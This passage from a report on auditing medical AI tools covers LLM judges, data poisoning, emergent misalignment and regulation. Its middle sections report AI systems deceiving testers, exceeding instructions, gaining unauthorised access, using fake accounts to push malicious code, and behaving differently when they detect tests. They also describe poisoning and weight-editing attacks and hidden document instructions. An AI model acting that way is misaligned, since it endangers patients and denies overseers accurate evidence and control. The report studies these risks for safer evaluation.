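Random rankings would get about 15 pairs right. GPT-5.5 got fewer right, largely because it favoured its own answers, which the physicians had ranked last on every measure. It favoured them most on accuracy and clinical utility.

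Like the physicians, the judges generally ranked OpenEvidence first. Doing so on all five measures would alone have given a judge at least 15 correct pairs. GPT-5.5 and the jury must each have ranked another system first on at least one measure.

These correlations are less precise than they look. Reversing one pair on one measure changes the average by 0.067, even when the pair is nearly tied, as some were. For example, the physicians' accuracy results for Claude and Gemini differed by only 0.6 points. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning, and Feng and colleagues had not tuned them on physicians' ratings, so a better set-up might well have agreed with physicians more. Still, two of the jury's three judges each agreed with physicians more than the jury did, so adding judges did not cancel out GPT-5.5's bias.

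Other studies have also found self-preference, but it is easy to confuse with general leniency. In the German study, four of five judges marked their own answers correct 8 to 16 percentage points more often than judges from other model families did. Philipp and colleagues did not adjust for how leniently each judge graded other models' answers, so leniency may explain some of the gap.

Afrasyab (July 2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, did make that adjustment. The study cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and tested whether four models would notice the missing information or answer as if they had everything. The same four models judged all 200 replies. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three approved 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 was also the most generous judge overall, and allowing for that reduced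 the gap from 16 points to 11.

The four models' overall preference for their own replies was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.04), but the evidence on GPT-5.5 alone was inconclusive. The preference was large enough to affect a ranking, with GPT-5.5 placing second when it was the only judge and third when the whole panel judged.

Bassett and colleagues found no self-preference in their jury, possibly because the judges compared each diagnosis with an expert's, which left less room for their own opinions. If so, reference answers would protect against self-preference better than a larger panel would.

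### Whether judges are too lenient

Two clinicians with no ties to the study's author or the model companies rated 50 of the replies in Afrasyab's experiment. One approved 52% and the other 70%. All four AI judges approved more than the stricter clinician (Grok 4.3 66%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 72%, Claude Opus 4.8 80% and GPT-5.5 84%), but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. How lenient the judges appear therefore depends heavily on which clinician they are compared with, and the two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies.

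The test material also had faults. The 50 replies answered 33 different prompts, of which 24 broke off mid-word and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that needed little clinical caution. Those seven tasks don't explain the judges' leniency, because the gap between the judges and the consensus of the three raters (one of whom was the author) widened from 21 points to 29 on the clinical prompts that really lacked important information. The cut-off prompts may explain part of it. The gap was 27 points where the prompt broke off mid-word and only 4 points where it ended naturally, although just 12 replies were to prompts that ended naturally.

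In other studies, the judges were stricter than physicians. In ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two physician groups, and the Johannesburg jury was about a point harsher than the panels. The task may explain why some judges are lenient and others strict. A judge grading caution may be lenient because a few hedging phrases can make a reply look suitably cautious, while one looking for specific content may give no credit for points that are only implied. Whatever the reason, auditors have to measure the direction of a judge's error rather than assume it.

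A consistent bias is fairly easy to correct. Bassett and colleagues used 330 scores from the expert panels to convert the jury's scores to the panels' scale, which removed the average gap. The correction matters most for pass marks, which depend on absolute scores. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with their trained judge, absolute scores changed more than rankings did, and four of the top five models stayed in the top five. MedSkillAudit's errors go in both directions and nearly cancel out, so no conversion table can fix them.

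Using several judges has had mixed results. In the studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, panels of different models were among the best performers, with agreement of 90% and 96%, but the tasks were well defined. Philipp and colleagues compared the possible groups of three, five or seven judges from a pool of seven. The best group's kappa was 0.001 higher than that of Gemini 3 Flash alone. Even when all the judges approve an answer, a clinician may disagree. All four of Afrasyab's judges approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those.

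A common proposal is to let automated judges grade routine cases and send difficult ones to people, which requires judges that can identify the difficult cases. The German physicians could decline to grade an answer outside their expertise. The typical physician declined for 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini had the same option and never used it in 19,000 ratings each. An auditor would have to find the difficult cases another way, such as by looking for disagreement between judges.

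### What an audit inherits from the model that runs it

A model that lacks the knowledge to do a task often cannot grade it. In the German study, five models both answered the questions and judged the answers, and the models that answered better were mostly the better judges.

| Model | Own answers correct | Kappa as a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% | 0.595 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.6% | 0.541 |
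| Gemma 3 27B | 43.1% | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.2% | 0.444 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.8% | 0.327 |

Nine of the ten possible pairs are in the same order in both columns, so a general score helps somewhat in choosing a judge, at least across such a wide range of ability. It is not enough by itself, as the small Qwen3-8B's result against GPT-5.1 shows.

The problem is worse when the same model does the work and grades it, because whatever caused a mistake may also cause the model to approve it. As a hypothetical example, suppose 100 of a model's outputs contain an error. An independent grader that catches 80% of errors will miss 20. If the model grades itself, and half of the errors come from false information that it also relies on when grading, it will miss those 50 and, at the same 80% rate, 10 of the others, for a total of 60. MedSkillAudit runs this risk because Claude does both jobs. A grader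 from another company would probably share fewer of Claude's errors, though some overlap is likely.

Automated judges also have weaknesses. Li and colleagues describe judges that rewarded fluent writing despite factual errors, and a prototype running on GPT-4o that changed the problem it was meant to mark. In another of the reviewed studies, Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and reached a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators, but its kappa fell to 0.24 when the researchers altered the concepts. This is worrying because an auditor's main job is to notice errors. A judge that agrees with experts on sound material therefore still needs to be tested on faulty material.

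An automated grader that agrees closely with physicians on one quality may not agree with them on another. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Williams and colleagues compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge reproduced the clinicians' ratings on only some of them. Bokov and colleagues therefore calibrated their own judge of AI-written second opinions separately for each criterion. Of 110 cases rated by physicians, they used 80 to adjust the judge's instructions and held back 30 to check the result.

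A skill audit could use the same method. Hou and colleagues traced MedSkillAudit's negative ICC for academic writing to its criteria on tone and length. If experts had rated tone and length separately on a few dozen outputs, their ratings could have revealed the problem before the audit scored any skills.

The calibration would apply only to the model that AIPOCH tested. Even with the same audit instructions, another model or a later version of Claude is a different grader with different knowledge and biases. Automating an audit therefore creates a new need to test the grading model again whenever it changes.

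## Faults that tests of the underlying model look for

A tool audit samples the tasks the tool is meant for, so even with perfect grading it can miss faults in the model that those tasks seldom or never bring out. This is the main reason to doubt that audits can fully replace tests of the model.

### False facts in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it copied from the web without checks. Someone who publishes enough false pages may therefore be able to plant misinformation in a model, an attack called data poisoning. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) simulated this attack by adding false medical information to The Pile, a popular training dataset. Eric Oermann, who also led the NYU comparison of OpenEvidence with general models, told NYU Langone that language models "heavily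 rely on unverified training data".

The misinformation made up only 0.001% of the training data, according to Amplyfi (2025), a company that writes about market intelligence. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, even a small amount of misinformation could produce a model that endangers patients. But *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* points out that the poisoned models could still do well on common benchmarks, and concludes that benchmark results cannot be the main evidence of safety.

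A benchmark could miss such a fault. If one question in 500 concerns the drug that an attacker lied about, a wrong answer lowers the score by 0.2 percentage points. A tool audit could miss it too. If one in 500 of the questions users ask a tool concerns that drug, an audit of 100 randomly chosen questions has an 82% chance of including none about it.

Rarely used drugs may be the easiest targets for false training data. When Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. A few hundred false pages might outnumber the accurate ones on a rarely used drug, though they would be a negligible share of the training text on blood pressure. An auditor who samples typical questions would also rarely ask about that drug.

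An attacker with access to a finished model can insert false information without tampering with its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes an experiment in which researchers did this by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. They confirmed the effect on 1,025 false biomedical facts, and the model did as well as before on other biomedical tasks. This matters most to developers who download an open model from someone they don't know.

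Both experiments show that such faults are possible, but not that any model on sale has them. They also give only limited support for safety evaluations, because an AI company that tests whether its model deceives people or exceeds its instructions would not necessarily notice false information the model had learned about one drug. Alber and colleagues built a more promising check, which compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established links between, for example, drugs and diseases. Because the check works on outputs, a tool's developer could run it on every answer without testing the model separately.

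A model can also have the right knowledge and still give a wrong answer. In *When Helpfulness Backfires*, researchers made illogical requests using pairs of brand and generic drug names, and models produced medical misinformation even when they knew enough to spot the flaw. The study is from April 2025, so current models may resist such requests better. An auditor can test for this fault, but must think to include requests with false premises.

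### Bad medical advice and behaviour outside medicine

Some medical developers fine-tune a general model, which means training it further on medical examples. This changes the model, so the original maker's safety test results no longer fully describe it. Fine-tuning on poor examples can make a model behave badly well beyond the subject they cover, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on the wrong answers from any of these fields caused broad misbehaviour. The subtly wrong answers, which a person checking the training data would be more likely to overlook, caused slightly more misbehaviour than the obviously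 wrong ones.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) gives rates for three models, each fine-tuned on bad advice in one field. The researchers gave each model 168 prompts from outside those fields and collected eight answers per prompt.

| Subject of the bad advice | Misaligned answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 360 of 1,344 | 26.8% |
| Finance | 464 of 1,344 | 34.5% |
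| Sports | 367 of 1,344 | 27.3% |

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2025 across several model families, with both large and very small changes to the weights. The paper also cites evidence that harmless versions of the training data do not produce comparable misbehaviour, so extra training alone is not the cause.

The researchers trained these models on deliberately bad advice, so a medical company whose examples are nearly all correct should expect a rate far below 27%. But the experiments show that a tool audit can completely miss a serious fault. A screening assistant that can answer only "include" or "exclude" could process thousands of abstracts without revealing that its model recommends harmful things in conversation. Asking the model ten open questions on other subjects would probably expose the fault. If each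 answer independently has a 26.8% chance of being misaligned, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the ten will be.

This test takes few resources, so anyone who buys a tool with a fine-tuned model should ask whether the developer has run it. An auditor could also run it if the vendor gives access to the model without the tool's restrictions, but that would be a general evaluation even if it were called an audit.

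### What safety evaluations caught and missed in 2026

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that testing a model can keep a faulty one from being released, which a later tool audit cannot do. Ray reports that the model was deceptive and willing to exceed its instructions without checking back. Yet OpenAI had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help, according to Gangwar. A buyer who looked only at ability would probably have wanted this model for an agent, the kind of tool where these faults do the most harm.

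Other faults were found by accident. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

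AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off, so nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often a hospital's agent would misbehave. But an audit of Mythos 5 as a literature-screening tool would have been unlikely to find this behaviour, however often it occurred.

Evaluators can also overlook what is in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, including one that contained the fourth case. That case dated from January and came to light only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *System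 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that, after these disclosures, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined the reasoning behind that estimate. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

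Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says the company redacted nothing and that no conclusion changed.

Published safety evaluations also have weaknesses and are not necessarily more reliable than audits. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. AI companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but, as with medical exam scores, outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

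A hospital can still use these evaluations to rule models out. If a developer reports that a model deceives its testers, the hospital has a good reason not to use it in an agent. A report that finds no faults is much weaker evidence that the model is safe to use in one.

### Models that recognise a test

A clean report is even weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also said that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which cites a report in The Decoder.

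A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour, so Anthropic has tried to measure how often the suspicion affects what the model does. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and an AI judge scores whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, it did so in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The main criticism in the post is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

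A model may behave better than usual when it treats a situation as a likely test, but it may also take more risks if it treats everything around it as unreal. In the four incidents that Anthropic examined, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

This uncertainty makes good results hard to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. In March, METR (2026) had already identified a risk that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was weaker because the model recognized tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

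Audits of medical tools face the same problem, since a model may detect a test from invented patients, neatly worded requests or simulated database replies. In AIPOCH's audit, Claude writes requests and, when a login is missing, simulates outputs. AIAIAI.FYI advises developers to make the data and tool responses in their test environments realistic, because inconsistencies can reveal the test.

Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in 4% of ordinary cases but never when it detects a test, and it detects three-quarters of the audit cases as tests. The auditor will measure a rate of 1%. Adding more cases of the same kind will make that figure more precise but no closer to 4%.

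A perfect test record is also weaker evidence if the model recognizes that it is being tested. After 300 cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would normally be 1%. If the model treated only 75 of those cases as real work, the upper bound on its failure rate in real work is about 4%.

The problem is probably smaller for accuracy than for conduct. A model that doesn't know which studies are relevant can't find out by noticing that it is being tested, though it might take more care. An audit that counts missed studies is therefore less affected than one that checks whether an agent stays within its task. To test an agent's conduct, an auditor could run the tool on past cases in a copy of the hospital's real software, then compare its conduct there with logs from daily use. If it oversteps more often in daily use, the audit result is too favourable.

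### Changes of model beneath an audited tool

A tool usually reaches its model over the internet, by sending each request to the AI company under a model name. Some names refer to a fixed version, but others refer to whatever version is current, so the AI company can replace the model without the tool's vendor changing any code. The vendor can also switch to another model to save money or improve speed. In either case, the doctor's screen may look the same.

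Models now change faster than anyone repeats audits with physicians. Gangwar reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, and had planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. If a tool has no public version number, as is the case with OpenEvidence, outsiders cannot tell whether a different result comes from a new model, a new search function or something else.

Rerunning a screening assistant's original audit cases would show whether a new model misses more relevant abstracts than the old one, but not whether it is more inclined to deceive or to act without permission. A model with those faults might make include and exclude decisions as well as the old one, or better. The vendor would need a safety evaluation of the new model, and the buyer would need to know which model that was. A hospital should therefore ask for a fixed model version and notice before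 any change, especially for a tool that can act without a person's approval.

### How much a tool's permissions matter

However, a fault in the model does harm through a tool only if the tool gives it a way to do so. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) makes the general point that the more access an agent has and the higher the stakes, the more harm it can do by exceeding its instructions.

Two hospital tools might run on the same model. One, a summariser, receives one patient's record and returns a page of text for a doctor. It has no internet access and cannot change anything. The other, an ordering agent, reads the same record but can also order tests and drugs and message staff.

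| Fault in the model | Effect in the summariser | Effect in the ordering agent |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief about a drug | A wrong sentence, which the doctor may notice | An order for the wrong drug or dose |
| Obeying instructions hidden in a document | A distorted summary | An order or message that nobody wanted |
| Going beyond the task | Irrelevant or unrequested text | Extra orders, or changes to existing ones |
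| Misreporting its own work | A summary that an auditor can compare with the record | A report of a safety check that it never made |

The hidden instructions in the second row can sit in a web page or a clinical note that the tool reads. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, they are often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. A skill package can carry them too, and an agent may be especially likely to follow them there because it loads skills for instructions.

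Suppose the model does something nobody asked for in one task out of 5,000. An audit of 100 random cases from either tool would miss this 98% of the time. In the summariser, the fault puts an odd passage in one summary out of 5,000. If the ordering agent handles 500 tasks a day, it takes an unrequested action about every ten days. A pharmacist who catches 90% of these would still let through three or four a year.

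A large audit of the summariser could come close to replacing a safety evaluation, because an auditor can compare every statement with the record and look for omissions that would change treatment. If the tool did well on several hundred varied records, evidence that its model sometimes hacks into other computers in cybersecurity tests should worry the hospital about the model, but it probably wouldn't change the decision to use the tool. Evidence that the model distorts documents when its input suggests that nobody is checking would matter to that decision, because that fault could reach a patient through a summary.

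Either piece of news should change the hospital's decision about the ordering agent. No audit of realistic size can rule out a rare unauthorised action, so the hospital also needs evidence about how the model behaves when it has the chance to exceed its instructions. The METR review shows that this evidence is currently incomplete even for the most closely examined models.

The hospital can make up for part of this by limiting what the agent can do. The agent could draft orders for a doctor to sign, or order only from a short list of routine blood tests. Drafting is the weaker safeguard because it relies on the doctor to catch errors, and the radiologists in the mammogram experiment readily accepted wrong suggestions. The ordering software can enforce a short list without relying on anyone's attention.

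The reply works only if the tool's permissions are what the hospital believes they are. Anthropic's four incidents happened because a system that was supposed to have no internet access had it. An auditor should therefore try to reach the internet, other patients' records and the ordering system from inside the tool. The auditor can do this without knowing how the model works internally.

AI tools also tend to gain permissions over time. A vendor might add a button to the summariser that sends the summary to the patient, and later another that books the follow-up appointment. Even if every summary stayed as accurate as on the day of the audit, the hospital would have to reconsider whether it knows enough about the model.

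## What checks of tools in use have found, and what regulators require

Hospitals often adopt a tool before anyone but its developer has measured how well it works. Outsiders who checked such tools later have sometimes confirmed the developer's figures and sometimes found them far too high.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals came to use the model, which is a fairly simple statistical formula rather than a language model.

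Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 study by Wong, Singh and colleagues, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67% of all sepsis cases.

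Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by flagging cases that doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

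Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and the new version did better than the old one at every site. The new version's alerts were already in use, so they may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. That would make the model look more accurate than it is, but sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels, so the effect was probably small.

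The second version still produces many false alarms. When the threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold was an alert score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected or get far more alerts.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study appeared, more than 100 health organisations were still running the first version, while 95 had the new one.

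*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from external validations of five Epic models.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in outside tests, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
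| Death, to prompt end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Patel and colleagues count the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models as falling short of Epic's ranges. The missed-appointment model fell further below Epic's number than the readmission and end-of-life models did, but Epic had published no range for it. Some of the outside studies covered only narrow groups, such as cancer patients, which may have lowered the pooled figures. A hospital could have relied on Epic's number for ward deterioration, but it had no way to know in advance which of the five numbers outside studies would confirm.

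### AI scribes

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to check and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or written consultations, not live visits, through three commercial scribes and audited the resulting 565 notes.

Claude Opus 5 searched the notes and flagged 5,898 possible errors that it considered important. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, with a third to break ties, and 618 remained. By this count, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Errors were concentrated in allergies and medications, invented patient identities, and physical examinations that never happened. In one telephone consultation, the scribe's note described an examination even though the clinician had said that one was impossible.

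The scribes had no access to patient records, which in many hospitals would supply names and dates. Leaving out invented identities and dates lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which ones had survived. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other 12 of 12. But the first also judged nine important candidates that the models had rejected and considered all nine real errors, so the 31.3% is probably too low by that clinician's standard.

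Fox and colleagues then measured how much the rate depends on the auditor. They took a fifth of the notes and changed only the instruction to the reviewing model. Under the strict instruction it confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors, and under a lenient one 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes contained an error. A buyer who compares one vendor's 10% with another's 30% may therefore be comparing two auditors. (The lead author writes from Composo, a company that evaluates AI output, and so has an interest in persuading buyers that such checks are necessary. The team has published its prompts and findings, so others can repeat the work.)

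Error rates in AI notes also need to be compared with those in clinicians' notes, because clinicians make mistakes too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a more independent comparison by the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of simulated visits. The AI notes were consistently lower in quality, according to RT Magazine.

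Ontario's experience shows that a buyer can run an audit and then largely ignore it. The province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave scribe vendors two simulated recordings and had medical professionals review the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) lists what they found in the notes from the 20 vendors that won approval:

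| Fault | Vendors (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
| Missed key mental-health details in at least one recording | 17 |
| Missed such details in both recordings | 6 |

Every approved vendor's notes contained some inaccuracy. Accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159. Vendors needed 371 points in total but no minimum score for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero on accuracy and still won approval.

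Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any one scribe makes mistakes. The test may also have favored the vendors, who produced their notes offline and could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result, though they had to declare that they had not edited the notes. The findings are also becoming dated, as the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) notes that they apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

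### A consumer health chatbot

The disputed finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies comes from Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race and sex. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency for each of the resulting 960 messages.

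The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, which came from only four case descriptions covering two conditions, an asthma attack and a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot underestimated the urgency in none of its 128 responses. Combining the two sets gives an error rate of 17%. The cases were not chosen to match what real users ask, so neither figure estimates how often users with an emergency would get bad advice.

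Some of the other results are harder to dismiss. In one case, a patient had thought about taking a lot of pills. The chatbot displayed its crisis-line banner in all 16 versions of the case without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Normal laboratory results do not make a suicidal patient safer, so this is a fault even if it rarely occurs with real users.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, the Macquarie University group that had objected to the multiple-choice format, reports two experiments with conflicting results. In the first, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care for an asthma case in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. In the second, six models answered the original 60 cases. On the four emergency descriptions,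 they underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses in the original format and in 50% when they answered patient-style messages freely.

The higher figure partly reflects the scoring. Every free answer that counted as an error had told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the graders placed in the category "within 24–48 hours". Many also told the patient to go to hospital if some further sign was present, but a single-message test gives the patient no chance to reply. The results from Fraile Navarro and colleagues weaken the 52% as a general estimate, but they do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because the product was unavailable in their region and they could not test it. In an earlier trial by Bean and colleagues, people did much worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone, which is a reason to expect that real use would be harder still.

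### What FDA authorisation shows

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device may go on sale. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
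| FDA authorisation | 1,357 | 100% |
| A linked registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| A linked peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| A trial of patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient-centred outcomes include death, serious illness, quality of life and the ability to work. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy instead.

These numbers are probably too low. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, some of which they could not open. They did not systematically look for unregistered studies and could not see companies' private ones. They also describe all 34 trials as prospective, although their table classifies four as retrospective. But only a very large undercount would change the main point. A separate analysis of 691 devices, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled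 Medical Devices*, found that only six had a randomised trial.

Some devices that never went through a clinical trial were still tested on past patients' data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* found that 68.6% of orthopaedic device applications reported this kind of analysis and 8.6% reported a formal clinical trial. The remaining 22.8% reported no clinical testing and relied on similarity to an older device.

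Of the 691 devices, 96.7% took the FDA's 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. If the older device never had a good trial, the FDA can clear the new one without one too. Devices of a new kind go through the De Novo route and high-risk ones through premarket approval, and both require the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

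Even an accurate device may not help patients. It has to tell clinicians something they don't already know, they have to act on it, and the action has to do more good than the false alarms do harm. The first Epic sepsis model illustrates the first condition. Of the 843 sepsis cases it flagged at Michigan, only 183 involved patients who had not received antibiotics in time. In the other 660, doctors had already started treatment promptly, so the alert could have added little. (Epic's model is useful here as an example of the problem, not of FDA review.)

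Device review is therefore a domain-specific audit with a limited purpose. It can establish that a product does roughly what its maker says, for the use its maker names. Finding out whether patients are better off requires a trial that compares care with and without the device. Without such a trial, the benefit is unknown, though some of the 1,354 other devices may well be helping patients.

### How the rules divide the work

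The EU's AI Act puts separate duties on companies that make general-purpose models and those that make high-risk systems. A general-purpose model's provider has to document the model, give companies that build products with it the information they need and, if the model poses systemic risk, run the evaluations in Article 55. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Its maker has to manage risks, control data quality, keep logs, allow for human oversight and show that the device is accurate and secure.

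The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. Its original text set August 2, 2027 as the start date for its rules on high-risk medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to August 2028 at the latest, so hospitals and vendors planning around 2027 may want to check the text in force. EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

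Many research tools fall outside the high-risk category. A screening assistant for systematic reviews is not normally a medical device, and the Act exempts systems built and supplied solely for scientific research.

The FDA reviews a device for its intended use. Clearance for software that flags possible strokes on a scan does not cover software that rules strokes out. The agency does not separately approve the general-purpose model inside a device, and US device law has no counterpart to Article 55. It also excludes some software that advises clinicians, if the clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, so the FDA does not review some tools for doctors.

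AI scribes may or may not count as medical devices. In April 2025 NHS England told health services in England to use only scribes registered with the UK regulator as Class I medical devices, which the Auditor General of Ontario notes with approval. Registration makes someone legally responsible for a scribe. But Class I is the lowest-risk class, and manufacturers generally assess their own Class I products, so registration is weak evidence that a scribe's notes are accurate.

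Neither the EU nor the US lets a company submit a domain-specific audit in place of a general model evaluation, or the reverse. A model provider in the EU cannot meet Article 55 by showing that a hospital product built on its model works well, and a device maker cannot meet its own duties with the model's safety report. The only substitution regulators accept is under the 510(k) route, where a device's similarity to an older one can take the place of a new clinical trial.

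### Accreditation and monitoring after launch

Accreditation usually examines an organisation. URAC, a US body that accredits health-care companies, now has a programme that covers how an organisation governs its AI. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes the programme from the point of view of an organisation that went through it. Good governance makes it more likely that somebody will test a tool and act on the result, but an accredited hospital can still use an inaccurate AI scribe.

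Monitoring is at an earlier stage. In November 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part, and its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI, and it has begun to receive them.

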